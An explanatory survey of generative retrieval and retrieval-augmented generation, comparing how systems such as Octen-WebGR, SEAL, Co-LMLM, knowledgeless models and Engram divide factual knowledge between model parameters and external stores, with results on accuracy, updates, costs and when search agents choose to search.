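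Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, scaled generative retrieval to 201 million web pages by choosing a task that suits it: navigational search, in which the user wants one particular page. Someone who types "nyt connections", for example, wants the New York Times puzzle. Octen, a company that develops a web search service, had records of which pages people clicked after each search. The researchers trained a model with about 4 billion parameters on 1.13 billion pairs of a query and a clicked page.

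Each page has an identifier of two new tokens. The first token names a group of similar pages and the second names one page in the group. Each token has 65,536 possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion identifiers. Constrained decoding ensures that every output identifies a page in the collection.

The test used searches from September 2026, the month after the training data ended. The table gives the percentage of navigational traffic for which each system ranked the right page first.

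| System | All navigational searches | New query, page with 11 or more training queries | New query, page with 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octen-WebGR | 59.6 | 30.9 | 14.3 |
| Vector search | 24.8 | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| Vector search plus click counts | 46.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 |
| BM25 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 25.5 |
| Table of past clicks | 58.9 | 0 | 0 |

Octen-WebGR is best at matching newly worded queries to pages that had many training queries. On rarely visited pages, BM25 and plain vector search did better. A simple table of past clicks almost matched the model overall, although it cannot answer queries it doesn't contain. Using the table first and the model for the remaining queries gave 62.5%, compared with 61.8% for the table with vector search.

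As the number of candidate pages grew from 2 million to 201 million, the score of Octen-WebGR, a generative model, fell by 4.7 points, while vector search's score fell by 22.2 points. In vector search, each extra page adds a vector that might lie close to the query by chance, whereas Octen-WebGR has learned to put little probability on pages that few people visit.

Xu and colleagues also asked commercial models to give web addresses from memory for a sample of the same traffic. The first address was the right page in 37.5% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 36.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 59.8% for Octen-WebGR. The commercial models identified the right website in just over half of cases, so many of their errors were wrong pages on the right site.

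The vector search in this comparison was at a disadvantage because it received only about 2% of the computing time used to train Octen-WebGR. On a public set of older Bing searches that includes more rarely clicked pages, vector search with click counts beat Octen-WebGR 21.0% to 16.2%. Xu and colleagues say that a search engine still needs a vector index for non-navigational searches such as "Where was Dante born?", which many pages answer.

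How often a model saw a page in training, and with how many different queries, mattered more than the model's size. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 32 million pages with 16 exposures to each query-page pair, ranked the right page first for 67.4% of the pairs. One with 14 billion parameters and two exposures reached 64.3%. But repeating the same queries did not help with new ones. On pages with at least 16 training queries, accuracy on new queries was 18.6% after training on two queries eight times each and 30.6% after training on 16 queries once each. Allen-Zhu and Li had similarly found that varied wording in biographies made facts easier to recall.

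### When the collection changes

Suppose someone adds a biography of Boccaccio to the three-document collection. Sorting it into the poets' group gives it the identifier 13, which the system can immediately add to its tree of valid identifiers. But the model hasn't been trained to link questions about Boccaccio to 13, so it is unlikely to choose that identifier.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Replication and Exploration of Generative Retrieval over Dynamic Corpora*. They trained each system on half of a collection, then added the other half in five equal batches without further training. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions for which the right document was among the top ten results. The first column covers the original documents before any additions, and the second covers the last batch.

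| System | Identifier | Original documents | Newest documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | none | 64.7 | 57.1 |
| Vector search | none | 82.6 | 62.4 |
| DSI | numbers from clustering | 71.8 | 20.5 |
| Ultron-URL | web address | 81.6 | 53.2 |
| SEAL | any run of words in the document | 80.9 | 72.5 |

DSI still found the original documents almost as often as before, but found the newest only about a fifth of the time. SEAL found new documents far more often than DSI did. It also found them more often than vector search did, except on MS MARCO, where vector search scored 61.9% and SEAL 55.9%.

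SEAL generates short runs of words and finds the documents that contain them, using a compressed, searchable copy of the collection's full text. A new document becomes available as soon as its text enters that copy, so SEAL's result does not show that parameters can take in new documents without training. The language model helps choose the search terms, but much of the information that identifies a document remains in that external copy.

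*Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (Bracher, 2026) tested SEAL and a related system, MINDER, on an artificial data set designed to expose the limits of vector search. Without extra training, SEAL found 92% of the relevant documents in its top two results and MINDER found 99%, while vector search found less than 3%. But BM25 found 86%, so much of the advantage may come from matching exact words. Bracher also found that generative retrieval struggles when identifiers are ambiguous.

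The alternative is to keep training the model as documents arrive. When Zhang and colleagues trained DSI on each new batch, mixed with some old documents, its score on the newest batch rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. Its score on the original documents fell only slightly more than it had without the added training.

Training on only the new documents does much more damage. Mekonnen, Tang and de Rijke (2026), in *A Parametric Memory Head for Continual Generative Retrieval*, used a similar series of batches and measured backward transfer, the average change in a system's score on earlier batches between the time it learned them and the end of the series. A model with numeric identifiers lost 55.7 points of mean reciprocal rank on part of MS MARCO. Adding all the new identifiers without further training reduced the share of questions about the original documents with the right one in the top ten by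 only 3.0 points. The loss therefore came mainly from changing the parameters, as with repeated edits, rather than from having more documents to choose between.

They reduced the loss by attaching a separate memory, a table of keys and values similar to those in Geva's account of feed-forward layers. At each step of writing an identifier, the model's internal vector selects a few matching keys, whose values adjust the scores of the tokens that the identifier tree allows. After training on a new batch, the researchers froze the rest of the system and updated only 10,000 of the memory's 160,000 values, avoiding those that earlier batches had used most.

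The memory reduced the loss on MS MARCO from 55.7 to 22.6 points. With identifiers made from titles and web addresses, it reduced the loss from 38.4 to 15.4. Vector search lost only 4.6 points. Yet at the end of the series, the best generative system had a higher average across all batches than vector search, 37.3 to 35.5, because it had done much better on each new batch. On Natural Questions, BM25 scored 44.9 and the best generative system scored 42.3. These collections are much smaller than the web, and the researchers did not test longer series of updates.

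### Passages the model writes itself

A generative retriever still points to documents that people wrote. Generate-then-read removes the documents altogether. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022) proposes the method, which has two steps:

1. The model receives the question and writes a background passage about it from memory.
2. A model receives the question together with this passage and gives an answer.

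Recitation, which Sun and other researchers proposed in 2022, is similar. The model first recalls passages like those in its training text and then answers from them.

Neither method adds information to the parameters, but a generated passage can supply the kind of cues that Gekhman and colleagues found useful in a model's thinking.

A generated passage can also make an error look better supported. Suppose someone asks where a minor fourteenth-century notary was born, and the model has no record of him. It might write a paragraph about his life that gives his birthplace as Pistoia. The reading step then takes "Pistoia" from the passage as its answer, which appears to rest on a source even though the model guessed it.

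Gao and colleagues introduced HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings, in 2022. The model writes a passage that might answer the question. The system converts this passage into a vector, retrieves real documents with similar vectors, and discards the invented passage. This helps because a short question often looks little like the document that answers it. Pradeep and colleagues addressed the same mismatch by writing questions for each passage.

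In the notary's case, HyDE might find the archive catalogue entry that places his birth in Prato, and the reader would then see the correct town. But the invented detail "Pistoia" may pull the search towards documents about other notaries from that town. HyDE also needs an index that contains the catalogue, so it improves retrieval but doesn't replace it.

A system could give the reading model both generated and retrieved passages. If they disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing between them, and counting passages is a poor one. Five generated passages that all name Pistoia are not independent sources, because they come from the same parameters. The right choice also depends on the question. A recent page should outweigh the model's memory on who is mayor of Florence, but not necessarily on where Dante was born.

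### Sources, updates and removals

In Stanford's *A Moderate Proposal for Radically Better AI-powered Web Search*, Omar Khattab, Christopher Potts and Matei Zaharia argue for keeping the search index. They imagine asking a language model when Stanford University was founded and receiving the answer 1891. The university was actually founded in 1885 and admitted its first students in 1891. The user could ask the model for its source, but would have no more reason to trust the citation than the answer.

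With constrained decoding, a generative retrieval model can name only documents that exist, and the user can open them. But a real document may not support the answer, so someone still has to read it to check. DSI and Octen-WebGR don't write answers, so they don't test the harder part of Metzler and colleagues' proposal, a model that writes an answer and cites the right documents for it.

The Stanford researchers would use language models to improve the index. Their ColBERT model represents documents and queries as vectors that capture meaning. Because it compares them in detail only at a late stage, the system can process documents in advance and respond quickly. A language model can then write an answer from the retrieved pages, with a link for each statement. One of their example questions is which Hall of Fame baseball player was voted most valuable in a game umpired by Red Flaherty.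 Answering it takes three Wikipedia pages, each of which a reader can check. A system built on ColBERT raised accuracy from 15% to 57% on HoVer, a test that requires combining several sources.

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender raised a different objection in 2022, that a generated answer replaces many sources with a single account. Someone who searches for the risks of red wine can compare a medical charity's page with a wine producer's. Someone who reads one generated paragraph can't make that comparison and may not see that the sources disagree. Metzler and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wanted answers to draw on authoritative sources, show where information came from and cover both sides of a controversial topic, but they presented these as goals and acknowledged that even measuring them would be difficult. In the test by Pan and colleagues, current models gave both accounts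 for only about half of the questions on which reliable sources disagree.

Generative retrieval can also narrow what people see, even though it returns pages. Octen-WebGR learned from clicks, so it favours pages that people already visit. It ranked the right page first for 78.0% of the traffic to pages in its original collection, but for 26.9% of the traffic to pages the researchers added later, most of which had few training queries.

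A search engine has a large advantage when facts change. The Stanford researchers point out that after a presidential election, a search engine can process the updated Wikipedia page and replace the index entry in a few milliseconds. Retraining a large language model takes far longer and costs millions of dollars. Generative retrievers cost less to update, but the main stage of Octen-WebGR's training took 127 hours on eight GPUs, and a new page can't appear in its results until the model has trained on it. About 19% of the navigational traffic in its test went to pages that nobody had clicked before.

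Removing a page is easier because Octen-WebGR keeps its identifiers in a table outside the parameters. Deleting one row removes the page from every result, as deleting an entry from a search index does, though the parameters may still contain traces of the queries that led to the page. A model that writes answers directly has no such table, so a developer who needs to remove a false claim about a person would have to change the parameters, where the claim may remain in another wording.

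## Dividing knowledge between parameters and an external store

A system with a search index can still answer many questions from the model's parameters alone, so its developer has to decide which facts the model should learn in training and which the system should look up.

### Looking up only the rare subjects

In 2023, Alex Mallen and other researchers published PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata triples. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its Wikipedia page views. Models answered questions about popular subjects fairly well from memory but did badly on obscure ones. Retrieved passages helped most with obscure subjects. With popular subjects they sometimes did harm, because a passage about the wrong person or work could cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

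The researchers turned this into a rule called adaptive retrieval. The system looks a fact up only if the popularity of the subject is below a threshold, which they chose for each relation using a separate set of questions. These invented figures show how the rule works:

| Monthly page views | Correct from memory | Correct with passages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 85% | 70% |

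If each group has the same number of questions, a system that never retrieves scores 52% and one that always retrieves scores 70%. A system that retrieves only for the first two groups scores 75%, with a third fewer lookups than one that always retrieves.

A larger model answers more questions from memory, so its threshold should be lower. But size helps much more with common facts than with rare ones. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for SmolLM2, a family of open models. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which covers ordinary trivia, rose from 14.7% for the model with 135 million parameters to 45.1% for the one with 1.7 billion. On PopQA, which covers rarer facts, it rose only from 18.9% to 24.0%, although the larger model had also trained on more than five times as much text.

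The largest commercial models now store nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the WikiProfile test, although they cannot recall every one. A retrieval threshold tuned on a model from 2022 would probably make them retrieve documents too often.

Popularity is also an imperfect guide because it does not show whether the answer changes or how often the training text states that particular fact.

### How large a store is worth having

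A developer can choose how to divide a body of text between training and lookup, instead of sorting questions. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They split up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection into 900-token passages and put these in an external store. For each question, the system retrieved the five passages whose vectors best matched it and put them before the question.

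They tested the models on nine benchmarks and measured how improbable each model found the correct answer. They then fitted a formula to this loss:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · N^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of stored tokens, all in billions. P is the loss without retrieval, and the rest of the formula is the gain from retrieval. Smaller models gain more if δ is positive, and models with less training per parameter gain more if ζ is positive. Both were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. The formula predicted the results of models left out of the fit with an average error of 6.3%.

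In the median case, a store with one token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain the researchers observed, and stores up to 20 times larger added little. They could not tell how small a store can be and still help, because the fitted value of η reached the limit they had set, one million. Even their smallest stores were apparently already past the size at which gains begin.

This does not mean a small store contains most facts. When the researchers read retrieved passages for factual questions, many were on the right topic but lacked the exact name or date. Such passages can still make the correct answer more probable. A store of 3 billion tokens could not hold even English Wikipedia, let alone local archives.

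### A 3-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-token store

Take the largest model in the study, with 3 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens of training text, and give it one stored token per parameter. The store holds about 3.3 million passages. With η at one million, the formula predicts that it gives

log(1 + 3 × 10⁶) / log(1 + 20 × 10⁶) = 14.9 / 16.8 ≈ 89%

of the gain from a store of 20 billion tokens.

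Singh and colleagues give rules for estimating the computing costs, in arithmetic operations:

- Training the model takes about 6ND, or 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (75 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.35 × 10²¹.
- Turning the stored passages into vectors takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹, because the retriever itself has 8 billion parameters. That is 3.6% of the cost of training.
- Each question takes about 2 × 10¹² to convert into a vector, and up to 2.8 × 10¹³ for the model to read the five passages.

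Based on their storage figures, scaled down, the store needs about half a gigabyte for compressed vectors, up to about 1 gigabyte more for the index structure, and up to 12 gigabytes for the text. The model's parameters take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

Building the store therefore takes little computing, but each lookup takes much more than answering from memory. Reading a 128-token question alone takes the model about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, and a question with passages needs about 40 times as much computing before the first word of the answer. After about 44 million questions, the lookups would have used as much computing as the training. A developer whose many users ask mostly common questions has good reason to skip retrieval where the model is reliable.

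### New text, old text and the kind of gain

The store in the main experiment held text that the models had not seen. Singh and colleagues also tested a store filled with the models' own training text. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, this store gave 72% to 92% of the gain that new text gave, and the difference mostly disappeared as training per parameter increased.

Retrieval therefore helps even when it adds no new information. The experiment does not show whether the models encoded the facts but failed to recall them, or never stored them.

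Small, lightly trained models gained most in the probability of the correct answer, but larger, more heavily trained models gained most in accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The pattern reversed as soon as the researchers compared the correct answer with the other choices, before they counted which answer ranked first.

An invented example shows how both can be true:

| Model | Correct answer: before → after | Best wrong answer: before → after | Final choice |
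|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1% → 1% | 0.2% → 2% | wrong |
| Large | 10% → 15% | 12% → 8% | correct |

The passages make the correct answer ten times more probable for the small model, but they raise the probability of the wrong answer just as much, perhaps because both fit the topic. For the large model, the correct answer becomes only 1.5 times more probable, but the model uses the passage to distinguish it from the wrong answer. Singh and colleagues found where the reversal occurs but did not test this explanation. Their accuracy result covers only multiple-choice questions. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where models write their own answers, exact-match accuracy barely varied, so the higher probabilities seldom led to correct answers.

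They also estimated that a stored token becomes worth more than another training token once a model has been trained on about 5 tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4). Today's models are trained on far more. Morris and colleagues gave the example of 15 trillion tokens for 8 billion parameters, which is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. The study behind the estimate went no higher than 150, and no higher than 25 for its largest model, so its formula is a weak guide to commercial systems.

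Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, tested language models with and without retrieval on 1,000 questions generated from Wikipedia articles from 2024 and 2025. The questions were hard for frontier models without documents. With retrieval, the models became about equally accurate, and the researchers concluded that a better retriever may be a cheaper way to raise accuracy than a larger model. Models that reason before answering were better at handling wrong passages and passages that contradicted the knowledge in their parameters.

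### Training a model to look facts up

Ordinary training puts facts into the parameters whether or not a store also holds them. Linxi Zhao and colleagues introduced limited-memory language models, which learn to look facts up from the start of training. The original version writes a query with a subject and a relation, receives the object from a store of triples, and continues its sentence. It can look up only facts that fit into a triple.

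Feldman and colleagues removed that restriction in Co-LMLM. Take the training sentence "Dante was born in Florence". Software marks "Florence" as a fact and writes a question that it answers, such as "Where was Dante born?" The model then learns by minimising

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) + 0.25 × (matching loss)

The sum leaves out the tokens of marked facts, such as "Florence", but includes the marker that opens each one. The matching loss trains the model's vector at the marker before "Florence" to be close to the vector of the question about Dante's birthplace and far from the vectors of other questions.

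After training, the system stores each marked fact with its vector and source document. When the model produces the marker in new text, the system finds the closest stored vector and inserts the corresponding fact, and the model continues from there. The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, and a larger one that adds web text has 2.2 billion.

The table gives scores in percent for models with 360 million parameters trained on the same text, using the Wikipedia store. The last column shows the much larger SmolLM2 model, trained on far more text.

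| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store switched off | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 | 45.1 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 | 24.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 | 57.2 |

Co-LMLM gained most on rare facts, where it beat a model almost five times its size, though the larger model still did better on common facts. Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM scored higher on SimpleQA Verified than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on a public leaderboard, but the leaderboard models answered from memory, while Co-LMLM could consult an external store.

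Switching off the store tests whether the facts moved out of the parameters. With the store off, Co-LMLM did much worse than the ordinary model on TriviaQA and T-REx, as expected if it had memorised less. The PopQA scores are weaker evidence, because the ordinary model scored only 1.6 points higher than Co-LMLM without its store. A model this small probably gets many of its PopQA points from answers that are easy to guess.

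A developer can remove a fact from Co-LMLM by deleting its entries from the store. In a test of forgetting facts about invented people, this worked without harming the model's other abilities, while a method that changed the parameters did harm them. The main weakness is the lookup. Most errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact. The model also failed to look some facts up, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Fine-tuning could also change the model's vectors, so a developer might then have to rebuild the store. Feldman and colleagues leave that problem open and tested no model above 360 million parameters.

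### Hiding the names

A simpler way to keep facts out of the parameters is to remove names from the training text. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced each name with a placeholder that gives its type and a number. "Dante was born in Florence" becomes something like "PERSON1 was born in CITY1". A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document but can get a different one in the next, so the model has no consistent name to attach facts to. When the model is asked a question, software replaces the names in the question and passages in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

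The researchers trained matched pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text. With 3 billion parameters and 2.5 billion training tokens, accuracy on LAMA without documents fell from 40.3% to 3.8%. The drop is partly a result of the procedure, because the questions are anonymised too, and no model could work out where "PERSON1" was born, whatever its parameters held. The low score means the system can't answer from memory, but it is weak evidence about how much the parameters contain. The anonymisation software also missed 10% to 13% of names in the training text.

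The better evidence comes from questions with documents. Given the relevant text, the same 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than its ordinary twin on LAMA, 49.8% against 46.8%. In a more realistic test, a BM25 search over Wikipedia supplied the passages to models with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model | Abstained: ordinary | Abstained: knowledgeless |
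|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

The relative gains are 26% and 20% on the two question sets but only 6% on FEVER. The knowledgeless model also abstained more often, which suits a system that should answer only from evidence. But it needs a document for every fact, even a well-known one such as Dante's birthplace. The models were trained on at most 20 billion tokens and fine-tuned on each benchmark, so a commercial model trained this way might behave differently.

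### A lookup table inside the model

Engram, from DeepSeek and Peking University, keeps the knowledge in learned parameters but moves some of it into a table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, start from the observation that a model spends several early layers working out that a string such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one person. A table can do this in one step. At each position, Engram uses the last two or three tokens to compute the addresses of some learned vectors, and joins these into one vector e. It then adds a share of this to the residual stream:

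output = α · (W_V e), with α = σ(h · W_K e / √d)

W_V and W_K are learned matrices, h is the current vector at that position, d is its length, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The formula leaves out normalisation and a final smoothing step. If the entry does not suit the context, α falls towards zero, so the entry has little effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each. One had the usual design, and the other used 5.7 billion of its parameters for the table. A third model had a larger table of 18.5 billion parameters.

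| Test | No table | Table of 5.7 billion | Table of 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

In models of equal size, adding the table barely changed the score on rare facts and helped more with reasoning. The researchers suggest that the table frees the early layers for other work. Consistent with this, the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model resembled those in about layer 12 of the ordinary one. Switching off the table cut factual scores to between 29% and 44% of their former level, while reading comprehension kept 81% to 93%. The researchers take this to mean that the model mainly stores its facts in the table. But a model trained with the table would also recall facts poorly without it if the table only helped it recognise names. Qwen models may similarly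 need early attention to assemble a name before they can recall anything about it.

The table's addresses depend only on the text, so a server can keep the table in ordinary memory instead of scarce GPU memory and fetch entries ahead of time. Adding a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed text generation by at most 2.8%. However, the entries are learned vectors with no source attached, so a developer cannot read or correct a fact in the table the way they could in an external store.

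### Search agents that start from memory

A system with a search tool can still depend on its parameters. The questions in *BrowseComp* are meant to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tested models such as Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.5 without tools, giving them four attempts at each question. Across BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and two broader benchmarks, the models got between 20.4% and 62.0% of questions right at least once. One of the broader benchmarks consists of expert-level academic questions, so the range does not come only from tests of search.

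In a second test, six models could search a fixed collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. Average success fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it, and MiniMax M2.5's fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models had apparently dropped correct answers when their searches found only irrelevant or misleading pages. The researchers see this as a failure because a good searcher should not be swayed by inconclusive pages. But for a user who wants sourced answers, dropping an answer that no page supports may be the right behaviour, provided the model then abstains instead of giving a different one.

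They also found that more than half of the search queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a model retrieved a document that supported the answer, it used the evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Starting from a guess is a reasonable way to search, but it helps only if the parameters hold something close to the answer.

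To keep models from relying on remembered facts, one test uses 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions are probably not much harder. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 but beat five of the others on the new questions, which suggests that BrowseComp partly ranks models by what they remember.

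### When models choose to search

Most assistants now leave the choice between memory and search to the model. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, an October study, tested this with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about widely known facts, and half about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training ended. The percentages show how often three of the models searched:

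| Model | Familiar facts | News | News, question mentions time | News, no mention of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast chose well when to search, but they relied partly on wording and searched less often when a question lacked a year or a word such as "recent". Mistral Small correctly answered 38 of the 39 questions it searched for, but it didn't search for most of the news questions. In 90 of those 152 unsearched cases, it chose the option for not having enough information, although a search could have supplied it.

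These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran each question once. They could not interpret the search behaviour of two other models because of faults in the test setup. GPT-5 mini also never received the instruction to search only for current or obscure facts. The test leaves out questions that ask about an old, obscure fact without giving a date, which are the hardest kind for deciding whether to search.

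*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other signals that developers have tried for deciding when to search. A system can ask the model whether it knows the answer, but models are poor judges of this. A system called Rowen rewords the question, or puts it to other models, and searches if the answers disagree. This can fail when a model gives the same wrong answer each time. Adaptive-RAG trains a classifier to sort questions into those that need no search, one search or several.

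Tang and colleagues point out that a wrong choice about whether to search is hard to detect because the system returns an answer either way. Running the search is the only way to find out whether it would have changed the answer.

### Cost, updates and sources

The designs differ in what a developer must do when a fact changes, and in what a reader can check:

| Design | Adding or correcting a fact | Source for an answer | Extra work for a lookup |
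|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model alone | Train further or edit parameters | None | None |
| Ordinary model with passages | Index the new document | The passages, if the model used them | A search, and reading up to several thousand tokens |
| Knowledgeless model with passages | Index the new document | The passages | The same, plus hiding and restoring names |
| Co-LMLM | Mark the facts in the document and index them | The document behind each copied fact | A vector search, one extra step and the copied text |
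| Engram | Train further | None | Up to 2.8% slower in the test |

Replacing a document in the store does not remove the old fact from the parameters, so an ordinary model may still give the old answer. It may also answer without searching. Cohen and colleagues let models choose whether to search and measured how often the retrieved evidence did not support their answers. On Natural Questions, this happened 21.5% of the time with the ordinary model and 13.2% with the knowledgeless model, which had learned almost no names.
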